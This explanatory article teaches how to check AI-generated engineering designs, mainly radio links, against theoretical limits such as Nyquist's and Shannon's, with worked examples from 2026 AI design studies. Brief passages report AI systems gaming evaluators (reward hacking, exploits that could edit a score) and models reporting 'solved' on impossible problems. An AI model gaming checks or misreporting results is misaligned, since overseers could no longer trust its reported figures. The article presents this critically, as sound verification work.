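# Checking AI-generated engineering designs against theoretical limits

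## What makes a performance claim impossible and not merely surprising?

A theoretical limit is an upper bound on a design's performance that follows from a theorem, a physical law or a hardware specification, under stated assumptions. Sadi Carnot found one for heat engines in 1824, and Claude Shannon found one for communication links in 1948. AI systems now propose radio links, GPU programs, optical devices and steel structures, and they report performance gains faster than anyone can build and measure the designs. Comparing a reported gain with the relevant limit is an easy way to find reports that cannot be true.

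A digital radio sends data as a sequence of symbols, each chosen from a fixed set of signal values called a constellation. Suppose an AI system proposes a radio link with a 16-point constellation and reports 6 bits per symbol. Even a receiver that identifies every symbol perfectly learns only which of the 16 values was sent. Since 2⁴ = 16, each symbol can carry at most 4 bits (log₂ M bits for a constellation of M points). Carrying 6 bits would require 64 points, so the reported figure is impossible regardless of the antenna, noise or software.

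Now suppose a designer reports that the link carries its 4 bits per symbol twice as far as any earlier design. An engineer should be suspicious of that claim too, but counting signal points does not rule it out, so someone will have to look at the evidence.

### How AI systems produce designs

In the simplest case, someone describes a problem to a language model and it replies with a design or a number, without any need for an outside program to check it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that each described an impossible state, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. The prompt gave no warning of this, and every reply had to end in "solved" or "cannot solve". Three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) rejected all 30. Three other recent models failed to reject 12 of their 90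 problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". In one problem of this type, a gauge reading showed the end of a beam 2.84 mm down, when according to the mechanics it should be 3.49 mm up. A program that reads only the status would miss the contradiction, which a person would find by reading the whole reply.

In an evolutionary search, language models write many candidate programs, an evaluator scores them, and the good ones become the starting point for the next round. The evaluator is also a program, such as a simulator, a test suite or a timer. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) used this method to design an equalizer, the part of a radio receiver that undoes the distortion a signal picks up in transit. One model proposed ideas, 32 workers turned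 them into code in parallel, and the evaluator returned an error score and a running time for each program. Sixty rounds produced 1,890 working candidates.

An agent can also operate the engineering software that human designers use. In *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 designed a satellite-navigation antenna with its amplifier in about two hours, using scripts to run an electromagnetic simulator, a circuit simulator and a board-layout program. Agents do less well on harder problems. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and agent software on 26 tasks, mostly optical devices and circuits. The best combination passed 5 of the 26 (19.2%). GPT-6 Astra submitted valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of those designs met their performance targets.

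These differences affect how far to trust a reported number. A written answer may rest only on the model's own arithmetic. The number from a search is the value its evaluator returned for the best of perhaps thousands of candidates. An agent's report may mix simulator output with the agent's own account of it.

### The parts of a claim

A gain is an improvement over a baseline, the existing design used for comparison, and it means very little unless the baseline is stated. For the equalizer that Aït Aoudia and colleagues selected, the metric, or quantity measured, was latency, the time needed to process one frame of data. The equalizer took 2.17 milliseconds per frame and the strongest conventional competitor took 7.76 on the same GPU, so the gain was about 3.6 times. A slower textbook method took 143.84 milliseconds, so it would have been equally truthful to report a gain of 66 times.

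A record is the best performance anyone has reached so far. The new equalizer set a record for its test conditions by losing fewer data blocks than every conventional method in the comparison. Nothing about that is suspect, because beating a record doesn't require exceeding a theoretical limit, which no design can do.

In the same group's other task, the system had to design a receiver that works without pilots, the known reference symbols an ordinary receiver uses to work out how the channel has changed the signal. Each symbol carried 6 bits, and the error-correcting code left 70% of them for information, so the link could deliver at most 4.2 information bits per symbol. The ordinary link used one symbol in seven for pilots, which lowered its maximum to 3.6. If both links deliver every block, dropping the pilots gains 16.7%, so a report of 30% under those conditions would be wrong. Aït Aoudia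 and colleagues also plot an "upper bound", the performance of a receiver that knows the channel exactly. This bound is useful for comparison but less strict, because it assumes a particular constellation and decoder, and better ones might exceed it.

A design can score well because of a flaw in the evaluator, without performing well. Such a design is called an exploit, and finding one is called reward hacking. The usual first defence is to isolate the evaluator from the AI system. Momeni and colleagues ran theirs in a separate container, where it rebuilt each final design and recomputed its performance. This prevents an agent from editing its own score, but the simulation can still be wrong. Aït Aoudia and colleagues warn that a search can overfit to the channel models and the hardware in its evaluator.

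### Bandwidth, noise and decibels

Most limits on radio links involve bandwidth and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Bandwidth is the width, in hertz, of the frequency range a signal occupies. The pilotless receiver, for example, worked on 72 subcarriers (narrow adjacent channels) spaced 30 kHz apart, for a bandwidth of 72 × 30 kHz = 2.16 MHz. SNR is signal power divided by noise power in the same bandwidth. The bandwidth matters because noise usually spreads evenly over frequency. A receiver with twice the bandwidth takes in twice the noise, so its SNR halves if the signal power stays the same.

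Engineers write such ratios in decibels, calculated as 10 × log₁₀ of the power ratio, so 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB is a factor of 100, and 3 dB is about a factor of 2. The equalizer search tested its candidates at signal-to-noise ratios of 13 dB and 16 dB. These are power ratios of 10^(13/10) ≈ 20 and 10^(16/10) ≈ 40, so the noise had about a twentieth and then a fortieth of the signal's power. The related unit dBm gives absolute power relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 mW and 30 dBm is 1 W. Multiplying ratios means adding decibels, so the amplifier in the navigation antenna, which has a simulated gain of 36.9 dB (a factor of about 4,900), would turn an input of −100 dBm into an output of −63.1 dBm.

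This is elementary, but language models still get it wrong. In *WirelessBench* (2026), 23% of the errors made by GPT-4o, now an old model, were mix-ups of unit or magnitude, such as dB for dBm. These errors almost vanished in agents that could call tools. In *EMRB* (2026), a benchmark on raw radio signals, questions on Shannon capacity had the lowest average score at their level, 43 out of 100. Shannon capacity is a one-line formula in bandwidth and SNR, but the models mostly went wrong before applying it, when they had to pick the right bandwidth and noise out of a scene with several transmitters.

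### Ceilings from strongest to weakest

A theorem sets the strongest kind of limit on performance, but only where its assumptions hold. *Integrated Sensing and Communications* (Ekin, 2026) derives one such limit for radar, the Cramér–Rao bound. No unbiased estimate of a quantity such as a target's distance can have a variance below this bound, where "unbiased" means right on average. A program that always answers "100 metres" has zero variance, which is below the bound, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it is biased. So when a result goes beyond a theorem's limit, the reader's first step is to check the theorem's assumptions. If they hold, the result is wrong.

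Physical laws rest on observation, not proof, but nobody has found a credible exception to the conservation of energy. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (2026) gives an airfoil with negative drag as an example of a request that a design system should reliably reject. The hard part of applying a law like this is accounting for all the energy that enters and leaves the device. In simulation, the navigation antenna radiated 28% of its input power on a cheap circuit board and 78% on a better one. For a passive antenna, 110% would be impossible. The amplifier a few centimetres away multiplies its input signal by thousands without breaking the law, because it also draws power from a supply.

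Data-sheet figures come next, and some are firmer limits than others. Heinrichs and colleagues report that their agent's first amplifier design exceeded the transistor's voltage limit of 2.25 V, which the agent noticed in the data sheet and corrected by redesigning the circuit. The transistor might well work for a while at 2.4 V, but the manufacturer does not guarantee it. A GPU's peak arithmetic rate is a firmer limit because it follows from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. It applies directly to AI-written GPU programs, whose makers have withdrawn some of the speed-ups they announced.

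A conjecture, which experts believe but nobody has proved, ranks below these. People confuse conjectures with theorems because the two can look identical in a textbook table of limits. A record ranks last, however long it has stood, because it describes only what people have achieved so far. For example, Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) lists a result that computes the Fourier transform in fewer than n log n steps. The result only lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, but that is enough to break a barrier dating from the 1960s.

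### Ceilings that moved in 2026

Labelling is complicated because the labels can change. In the autumn of 2026, several changed within weeks, mostly through AI.

The Max-Cut problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is very hard, but a method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s quickly finds one with at least 0.878 of the best possible number of links. Until October 2026, a fast algorithm that guaranteed 0.90 would have contradicted only the Unique Games Conjecture, which many experts doubted. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, the conjecture is roughly that when many constraints must be satisfied at once, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find.

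On October 6 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who notes that OpenAI also proved the hardness of Max-Cut directly, without going through the conjecture. A fast algorithm with a guarantee of 0.90 would now imply P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the Max-Cut ceiling remains conditional, but on an assumption that far more people accept. The ceiling also applies only to guarantees that hold for every network, so an AI-written solver could come within 1% of the best split on a hundred test networks without contradicting it.

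Another limit, by contrast, was only an assumption. Several new encryption standards rely on quantum computers being unable to solve a structured variety of lattice problems, which involve regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November an AI system at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which grows far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that nobody can still consider those problems hard for quantum computers.

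However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, calls the computation needed to attack today's standards "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The speed-up grows with one dimension of the lattice, and the standards keep that dimension at 256. A reviewer who in October dismissed a quasi-polynomial attack as impossible would have been wrong by December, but would still have been right to dismiss a report that someone had used this algorithm to break the standards in practice.

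OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October removed the premise of many proofs that a problem needs a long computation. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm that attains the main bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

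A record can also turn out to be a limit. In October OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, well below the previous best exponent of roughly 2.37. Many experts expected the exponent to fall to 2. But in late November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. A claimed algorithm with exponent 2.2 would have looked like a welcome new record at the end of October, but by December it was known to be impossible, even if nobody had yet found the error in it. Limits therefore need dates, and a language model with older training data will tend to get recently changed ones like this wrong.

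### Why good evidence cannot save a claim above a theorem

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 reports of record-beating designs are true. A simulation confirms 95% of the true reports and, because of bugs, exploits and unit errors, 5% of the false ones. It therefore confirms 95 true reports and 45 false ones. Passing the simulation raises the chance that a report is true from one in ten to about two in three, which is what evidence should do for a surprising claim.

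Now take 1,000 reports of designs that exceed a limit set by a theorem whose assumptions hold. All of them are false, but the same simulation still confirms about 50. A better simulator would confirm fewer, but those would still be false. In practice nobody is quite certain that the assumptions hold, so suppose that one of the 1,000 reports is true and the reviewer applied the wrong theorem to it. A confirmed report then has about a 1 in 50 chance of being true. Running the same simulation again barely helps, because the same bug produces the same number. The useful next step is to look for the error, either in the claim or in the calculation of the limit.

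Claims that beat a record deserve gentler treatment than claims that exceed a theoretical limit, increasingly so because AI systems now often beat records legitimately. The equalizer did, and so did the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine described in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026). It used 8.1% less steel per unit of capacity than a design that human engineers had optimised. A saving of that size violates no known limit, so the sensible response is outside review. The design passed such a review and received an Approval in Principle from the China Classification Society.

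### Why the check comes first

Looking up a limit and converting a claim into its units takes minutes, and for the 16-point constellation it takes seconds. Everything after that takes more time or money. One detailed electromagnetic simulation of the navigation antenna ran for three to five minutes, and the agent needed many. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), one simulation of a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open, takes about two hours. Each of the two searches by Aït Aoudia and colleagues occupied 16 GPUs for about four days and cost about $2,500 in language-model fees. Fabrication and measurement add further time and expense. Heinrichs and colleagues had not yet built their antenna when they published, so all its performance figures are simulated.

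Some automated systems already check designs against rules before simulating their performance. The stent loop tests each new shape against geometric rules before starting a two-hour physics calculation. Momeni and colleagues put circuit designs through roughly 50 checks, including geometry, wiring and temperature, and simulate the performance only of designs that pass every required check. Such systems could check designs against a theoretical limit at the same stage, without a simulator.

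## How many bits can a constellation carry, and how much spectrum does it need?

For a radio link, the quick check is a multiplication. The constellation sets how many bits each symbol can carry, and a practical link then gives some of that up to error correction, to symbols that carry no data and to the sloping edges of its spectrum. What remains is the spectral efficiency, the number of information bits the link delivers per second in each hertz of bandwidth:

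spectral efficiency = log₂ M × code rate × data fraction ÷ (1 + roll-off)

### From signal points to information bits

A modulator cuts the incoming data into blocks of b bits and assigns a signal point to each of the 2ᵇ possible blocks, as Gallager (2006) explains in *Channels, modulation, and demodulation*, a chapter of his MIT lecture notes. A constellation of M = 64 points therefore carries 6 bits per symbol.

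Only some of those bits carry information. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and the code rate is the fraction of bits left for information. At a code rate of 0.7, the 6 bits per symbol carry 4.2 bits of information, so someone who reports 6 information bits per symbol for this link has left out the code rate. A designer can raise the rate towards 1, but the receiver then has less redundancy for correcting errors.

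The data fraction accounts for pilots and guard intervals. A guard interval is time between symbols that keeps the echoes of one symbol out of the next. If 12 of every 14 symbols carry data, the average falls from 4.2 to 3.6 bits per symbol. The simplest case has no pilots or guard intervals, so its data fraction is 1 and the average stays at 4.2.

### Nyquist's limit on the symbol rate

The remaining factor concerns spectrum. A transmitter sends each symbol as a pulse, and a pulse that fits in a narrow band usually lasts much longer than the interval between symbols, so neighbouring pulses overlap. In 1928 Harry Nyquist worked out that this overlap does no harm as long as every pulse passes through zero at the instants when the receiver samples the other symbols. Otherwise each sample contains traces of neighbouring symbols, which engineers call intersymbol interference.

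This condition limits how fast a link can send symbols. Suppose the receiver takes a sample every T seconds. Frequencies 1/T apart look identical in the samples, so the spectrum of the sampled pulse is a sum of copies of the original spectrum, shifted by multiples of 1/T. A pulse that equals one at its own sampling instant and zero at all the others has a flat spectrum after sampling, so the copies must add up to a constant. If the original spectrum is narrower than 1/T, there are gaps between the copies and the sum isn't constant. The pulse therefore needs a bandwidth of at least 1/T, and a link with W hertz can send at most W symbols per second.

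Each of these symbols is a complex number that sets two amplitudes, one for a cosine wave at the carrier frequency and one for a sine wave. The limit for a single stream is thus one complex symbol per second per hertz. (A transmitter with several antennas can sometimes send several streams at once.) Textbooks also state the limit for signals that have not yet been shifted up to a carrier frequency, as two real symbols per second per hertz. Both versions are correct, but a designer who multiplies the two real symbols by the 6 bits that each complex symbol carries in a 64-point constellation will get 12 bits per second per hertz, twice the true maximum.

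Only the sinc pulse attains the limit exactly, but it is impractical because its tails shrink so slowly, in proportion to 1/t, that the filters that produce it must be very long. Engineers prefer pulses whose spectrum tapers off gradually, because their tails can shrink as fast as 1/t³. The taper takes up extra bandwidth, and the roll-off is that extra bandwidth as a fraction of the minimum. Gallager mentions roll-offs as small as 0.05–0.10, while TU Berlin's *Pulse Shaping and Nyquist Criterion* gives 0.15–0.35 as the practical range.

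With a roll-off of 0.25, a link needs 1.25 hertz for every symbol per second. The 64-point link carries 4.2 information bits per symbol, so it delivers 4.2 ÷ 1.25 = 3.36 bits per second per hertz. In a 20 MHz channel, it sends 16 million symbols per second, which carry 67.2 megabits of information. Using 2 of every 14 symbols as pilots would reduce that to 57.6 megabits per second.

Wrong figures for such a link often show which factor the designer left out. A figure of 84 megabits per second (4.2 × 20) omits the roll-off, and 120 (6 × 20) omits the code as well. If the report gives 20 million symbols per second in that channel, the designer has assumed the ideal pulse even though the design specifies a real one.

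### Links that signal faster than Nyquist's limit

Nyquist's limit assumes that the link has no intersymbol interference, but some designers accept interference to send data faster. In faster-than-Nyquist signalling, the transmitter sends pulses closer together than the limit allows, and the receiver has to separate them. *Impact of Spectrum Sharing on the Efficiency of Faster-Than-Nyquist Signaling* (El Hefnawy and Kramer, 2014) recounts Mazo's 1975 finding that a transmitter can send binary signals up to 25% faster without bringing the two most similar signals closer together. Two binary signals sent in parallel make a 4-point constellation, which could then carry up to 2.5 bits per second per hertz instead of 2.

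So a figure of 1.2 symbols per second per hertz can be correct if the design includes some measure against the interference. For example, *Faster-Than-Nyquist Signalling* (2025), a thesis, explores ways of allocating power and data that reduce the interference's effect. If the report mentions no such measure and describes an ordinary receiver that makes a separate decision on each sample, the figure is wrong.

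Comparing such a link with an ordinary one by constellation size is also misleading. El Hefnawy and Kramer point out that the overlap creates new signal levels, so a transmitter that nominally uses 4 points sends a larger set of signals, with memory from one symbol to the next.

Some reported gains from faster-than-Nyquist signalling came from how researchers measured bandwidth. Earlier studies counted only the band between the two frequencies at which the signal's power has fallen by half. For the usual tapered pulses, that width stays the same however large the roll-off is, so the extra bandwidth in the tapered edges isn't counted. By this measure, faster-than-Nyquist links substantially exceeded the spectral efficiency of the ideal sinc pulse. El Hefnawy and Kramer instead placed many users side by side and counted the interference between neighbours. The sinc pulse then had the highest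 spectral efficiency, and efficiency fell steadily as the roll-off grew. For the 64-point link, leaving out the edges would raise the calculated efficiency from 3.36 to 4.2, a 25% gain with no change to the hardware.

### Ceilings on percentage gains

AI systems usually report improvements as percentages, and the same formula limits those too. Suppose a system replaces a 16-point constellation with a 64-point one and reports 300% more data. There are indeed four times as many points, but the number of bits per symbol rises only from 4 to 6, which is 50%. Each further quadrupling adds another 2 bits to a larger total, so the percentage keeps shrinking:

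| Change in constellation | More points | More bits per symbol | Extra signal power for the same spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 | 300% | 100% | 7.0 dB |
| 16 to 64 | 300% | 50% | 6.2 dB |
| 64 to 256 | 300% | 33% | 6.1 dB |
| 256 to 1,024 | 300% | 25% | 6.0 dB |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 300% | 20% | 6.0 dB |

The last column follows from Gallager's formula for a square grid, in which the average energy per symbol is proportional to M − 1 when the distance between neighbouring points stays fixed. Going from 1,024 points to 4,096 takes four times the power for a fifth more data. Noise, which the counting argument leaves out, limits how many points a designer can use, and the Shannon limit makes this precise.

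These percentages also assume that the code rate stays the same. Denser constellations are more easily corrupted, so they often need more redundancy. If a link moves from 16 points at a code rate of 0.8 to 64 points at 0.7, it goes from 3.2 information bits per symbol to 4.2, a gain of 31%.

Removing overhead can increase throughput only by a limited amount. Dropping pilots that take 2 of every 14 symbols gains 16.7%, as worked out earlier, and not 14.3%, because the baseline is the 12 data symbols. For the link with 64 points, a code rate of 0.7, these pilots and a roll-off of 0.25, spectral efficiency starts at 2.88 bits per second per hertz. A redesign that keeps the constellation and the code could reach 4.2, or 46% more, by eliminating the pilots and the roll-off. Removing all the code's redundancy as well would give 6, a gain of 108%. If an AI system reports that it has tripled the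 throughput of this link with the same constellation and bandwidth, reviewers can reject the claim without examining the algorithm, unless the baseline was losing much of its data to errors.

A 64-point constellation carries at most 6 bits per symbol however its points are arranged, so a design that claims 7 bits from a new 64-point geometry is wrong. The arrangement can greatly change the tolerance to noise. If the 64 points lie on a circle, the closest neighbours are about a third as far apart as in a square grid with the same average power. The circle therefore needs about ten times the power to match the grid's spacing.

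Improving on the square grid is much harder. Agarwal (2026), in *Alternative Shapes of Modulation Schemes Detailed Exposition and Simulation Methodology*, puts the advantage of a hexagonal grid at roughly 0.6 dB and the square grid's loss relative to the ideal distribution of signals at about 1.53 dB. A report that a new arrangement of 64 points saves 6 dB over the square grid on a channel with only random noise is therefore hard to believe.

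Another option is to send the low-energy points more often than the others. This saves power but carries fewer than 6 bits per symbol on average, because 64 points carry the full 6 only when all are equally likely. A designer can still use the better noise tolerance to carry more data by raising the code rate or the number of points, M, both of which are in the formula.

These improvements may also be smaller on realistic channels. In *End-to-end Learning for OFDM*, Ait Aoudia and Hoydis (2020) trained constellations with neural networks. The gains that others had seen on channels with only random noise vanished on a realistic mobile channel, where the receiver does not know exactly how the channel has distorted the signal. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis instead got their improvements by using fewer pilots or none.

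### An AI-designed receiver that passes

We can try these rules on a real AI-generated design, the pilotless receiver. It was produced by the AI Telco Engineer, the NVIDIA search system that also designed the equalizer. *The AI Telco Engineer* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) presented a first version of the system in April and tested it on three smaller tasks. In one, the system had to estimate a channel whose statistics it was given, and it produced variants of the standard textbook filter. The pilotless receiver, published in July, was a harder problem because no textbook solution existed. Only neural networks could do the job, and engineers cannot easily see how a neural network reaches its answers or extend it to new settings. The AI system had to find an explicit algorithm that performed as well.

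Pilots are useful because the channel multiplies each symbol by an unknown complex number H, which stretches and rotates the constellation. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so without pilots a receiver cannot determine which of four orientations is correct. The task therefore used an irregular 64-point constellation that a neural network had learned by the 2020 method. No rotation short of a full turn maps this constellation onto itself. Its points average to zero, which rules out a hidden pilot in the form of a constant offset. The AI system designed only the receiver and could not alter the constellation.

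The search ran for 42 generations with 32 workers each and produced 1,240 working receivers. The evaluator measured each receiver's running time and its block error rate, the share of coded blocks it fails to recover. It compared the error rate with that of an ordinary pilot-based link at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 20 dB. The first generation tried more than a dozen kinds of receiver, and most did badly.

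The key step was to estimate H from averages, which works because H hardly changes over a small patch of neighbouring symbols. The average of the squared received samples is roughly H² times the average squared constellation point, which is known in advance. Dividing the first average by the second and taking the square root gives an estimate of H, except for its sign. Third, fourth and sixth powers work the same way but with more ambiguity, and together the four powers give 15 candidates for the phase of H. The receiver keeps the candidates that best fit the received samples to the constellation, then alternates between estimating the symbols and re-estimating the channel.

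A second idea was to keep several candidates to the end and weigh them all when computing the bits, instead of committing to one early. The best error score, reached in generation 25, was 1.02, meaning that the receiver's block error rate was about 2% higher than the pilot-based link's, on average over the two test points. For example, the receiver would lose 10.2% of blocks where the pilot-based link lost 10%.

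Aït Aoudia and colleagues measure the result as goodput, the rate of correctly received information bits:

goodput = (1 − block error rate) × code rate × data fraction × bits per symbol

This is the earlier formula with a factor for lost blocks and without the division by bandwidth. The link uses OFDM, the method behind Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G, which splits the band into narrow subcarriers. Goodput here is measured per resource element, which is one subcarrier for one symbol. The ceilings are still 4.2 information bits without pilots and 3.6 with them, but now per resource element. No candidate in the search could exceed 4.2, because the task fixed every factor except the block error rate.

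The goodput formula ignores the cyclic prefix, a guard interval that OFDM sends before each symbol. With a 33.3-microsecond symbol and the standard 5G prefix of 2.34 microseconds, symbols take up about 93% of the transmission time. Multiplying the figures above by this fraction converts them to ceilings of roughly 3.9 bits per second per hertz without pilots and 3.4 with them.

### When the gain can exceed 16.7%

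The 16.7% ceiling holds once both links deliver practically every block. At low signal-to-noise ratios, the gain can look much larger. If the pilot-based link loses 30% of its blocks and the pilotless one loses 10%, their goodputs are 2.52 and 3.78, a gain of 50%. As the pilot-based link's losses approach 100%, the percentage gain grows without limit, although the pilotless link never delivers more than 4.2 bits. Checking the absolute goodput before the percentage is therefore safer. If the pilot-based link loses nothing, the pilotless link can lose up to one block in seven before its advantage disappears.

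The AI-designed receiver's gain is legitimate. Its error score of 1.02 means that it gained nothing from fewer errors under the search conditions, so the improvement there had to come from the reallocated pilots. Aït Aoudia and colleagues then tested it on two channel models that the search had not used, one with a direct line of sight and one without. Its goodput matched the neural receiver's on both, and the researchers attribute the gain over the pilot-based link to the reallocated pilots. The neural receiver had already saved the pilots, so the AI system's contribution was an algorithm that people can read.

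The 16.7% ceiling also depends on the baseline, which used 24 of every 168 resource elements for pilots. The baselines in the 2020 work used only 6 or 12. Removing those pilots allows gains of at most 3.7% and 7.7%, respectively, and the reported gains were indeed 4% to 8%.

A later system gained more than removing overhead could explain. In *Trimming the Fat from OFDM*, Ait Aoudia and Hoydis (2021) removed the cyclic prefix as well as the pilots and reported a gain of at least 18% over a conventional link. In their simulation the prefix took up 6 samples for every 72 of signal. If the pilot patterns were the same as in 2020, the freed overhead explains at most 12% or 17%, depending on the pattern. The rest has to come from the conventional link's errors, and its receiver did have the highest error rates in the comparison.

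In a more extreme case from the 2020 work, a neural receiver with the same sparse pilots as the conventional receivers achieved nearly 25% more goodput at high speed. It freed no symbols for data, so the entire gain came from fewer errors. The 2020 goodput formula counted correct bits rather than correct blocks, so a receiver that guessed every bit at random would still score half the maximum. The 2026 formula is harder to inflate because it counts no bits from a failed block.

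Aït Aoudia and colleagues plot an upper bound for a link with exact channel knowledge. The bound assumes ordinary square-grid symbols on every resource element, so it also levels off at 4.2. A design could exceed this curve while staying below 4.2, though that would be surprising. A reported goodput above 4.2, with this code and these 64 points, would be an error.

Goodput does not measure computing time, and the AI-designed receiver is slower than the neural receiver it imitates, taking 1.23 milliseconds on an NVIDIA workstation GPU against 0.694. The neural receiver consists mostly of convolutions, which GPUs run very efficiently, while the new algorithm uses operations that are harder to run in parallel. Aït Aoudia and colleagues suggest that custom GPU code could make it faster, but they have not tried this yet.

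## How is a link claim tested against the Shannon limit?

Noise sets a further ceiling on the rate of a radio link, and Shannon's theorem gives its value:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is expressed as a plain ratio, not in decibels. Dividing C by B gives the maximum spectral efficiency, log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second per hertz.

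### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to a link that sends a single stream of symbols, with limited average power, through white Gaussian noise. White noise has the same power at every frequency, and Gaussian noise has values that follow a bell curve. Links with several antennas or other kinds of noise have different limits.

Costello and Forney (2006) explain the two halves of the theorem in *Channel Coding*, a history of the search for good error-correcting codes. No scheme can communicate reliably at a rate above C. Below C, a long enough code chosen at random will almost certainly work, given a good enough decoder. Designers therefore need long codes to get close to the limit, but the limit applies to short codes too.

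The Shannon limit C applies to reliable transmission, so a link that tolerates errors can run faster than C. If a fraction p of the delivered bits may be wrong, the maximum rate rises to C ÷ (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The increase is only 0.02% at one wrong bit in 100,000, but 9% at one in 100 and 88% at one in 10. Checking a reported rate therefore requires the error rate that goes with it.

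### Why no code can exceed it

The proof is easiest to picture as a packing problem. A block of n complex symbols has 2n real coordinates, so each message corresponds to a point in 2n-dimensional space. Noise shifts every coordinate by a random amount. In a long block these amounts average out, and the total shift has nearly the same length every time, √(nN), where N is the noise power. The received point therefore lies in a ball of radius about √(nN) around the transmitted point.

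The power limit confines the whole arrangement. If the signal power is P, practically all received points lie in one large ball of radius √(n(P + N)). The receiver can tell two messages apart only if their noise balls barely overlap, so the number of messages cannot be much greater than the number of small balls whose volume fits into the large one. In 2n dimensions volume grows as the radius to the power 2n, and the ratio of the volumes is

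((P + N) ÷ N)ⁿ = (1 + SNR)ⁿ

Choosing one of (1 + SNR)ⁿ messages, each n symbols long, conveys n log₂(1 + SNR) bits, or log₂(1 + SNR) bits per symbol. Nyquist's limit allows B symbols per second in B hertz, and multiplying the two gives Shannon's formula, B log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second.

The argument holds however the designer picked the points, so it applies equally to a code from a textbook, a neural network or an evolutionary search.

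### The energy needed per bit

Many reports give no SNR and instead state Eb/N0, the energy received per information bit divided by the noise power per hertz. Converting the limit takes two steps. A link that delivers R bits per second receives a signal power of Eb × R, and the noise power in its band is N0 × B. With e for the spectral efficiency R ÷ B, this gives SNR = e × Eb/N0. Shannon's formula requires an SNR of at least 2ᵉ − 1, so

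Eb/N0 ≥ (2ᵉ − 1) ÷ e

The right-hand side shrinks as e falls. For very small e, 2ᵉ is approximately 1 + e ln 2, so the minimum Eb/N0 approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693, or −1.59 dB. No link on such a channel can operate with few errors at an Eb/N0 below −1.59 dB, whatever its bandwidth, constellation or code.

| Spectral efficiency (bits/s/Hz) | Minimum SNR (ratio) | Minimum SNR (dB) | Minimum Eb/N0 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
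| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 11.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 63 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 255 | 24.1 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 30.1 | 20.1 |

In the lower rows, two more bits per second per hertz require a signal-to-noise ratio about 6 dB higher, as they did for square grids. Adding bandwidth can raise the data rate without more power, but the gain is limited. If signal and noise power are equal in a 1 MHz band, the capacity is 1 megabit per second. Spreading the same signal power over 2 MHz raises the capacity to 1.17 megabits per second, and over 10 MHz to 1.38. Even unlimited bandwidth would give only 1.44, because widening the band also adds noise.

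Thermal noise at room temperature has an N0 of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the −1.59 dB floor means a receiver with that noise must collect at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

### Testing a claim

Suppose an AI system reports a link that delivers 8 bits per second per hertz at an SNR of 20 dB, which is a power ratio of 100. The Shannon limit at that SNR is log₂(1 + 100) = 6.66 bits per second per hertz, so the claimed rate exceeds the limit by 20%. In a 20 MHz channel, the link would deliver 160 megabits per second, but at most 133 are possible. Checking the constellation size alone would not reveal the error, because 256 signal points can carry 8 bits and a larger constellation would leave room for error correction.

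The table gives the same result in decibels. A spectral efficiency of 8 needs an SNR of 24.1 dB, and the link's SNR is 4.1 dB lower. If the report uses energy per bit, the figure will be 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5, or 11.0 dB, against a minimum of 15.0 dB. Costello and Forney call the ratio of the actual SNR to the minimum the normalised SNR. It is above 1 (0 dB) for any possible link, whatever the spectral efficiency, so it is convenient for comparing designs of different speeds. Here it is 0.39, or −4.1 dB.

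The pilotless link passes this test. On a channel with only noise, its 4.2 information bits per symbol would need a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 12.4 dB, and the AI system tested receivers at 15 and 20 dB during its search. A mobile channel also fades, so the real margin is smaller.

The formula also limits percentage gains. On a noise-only channel with an SNR of 15 dB, capacity is 5.03 bits per symbol, so redesigning a link that already delivers 4.2 can increase its throughput by at most 20% at the same power and symbol rate. At 20 dB, the limit is 59%. If an AI system reports doubling such a link's throughput at either SNR, it has made an error or changed the power or bandwidth.

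### Tighter ceilings for a given constellation

Shannon's formula assumes the transmitter can use any signal values. A fixed constellation of M points carries at most log₂ M bits per symbol at any SNR. At 30 dB, a 16-point constellation therefore carries at most 4 bits per symbol, although the formula allows 9.97. A reviewer should calculate both limits and use the lower one.

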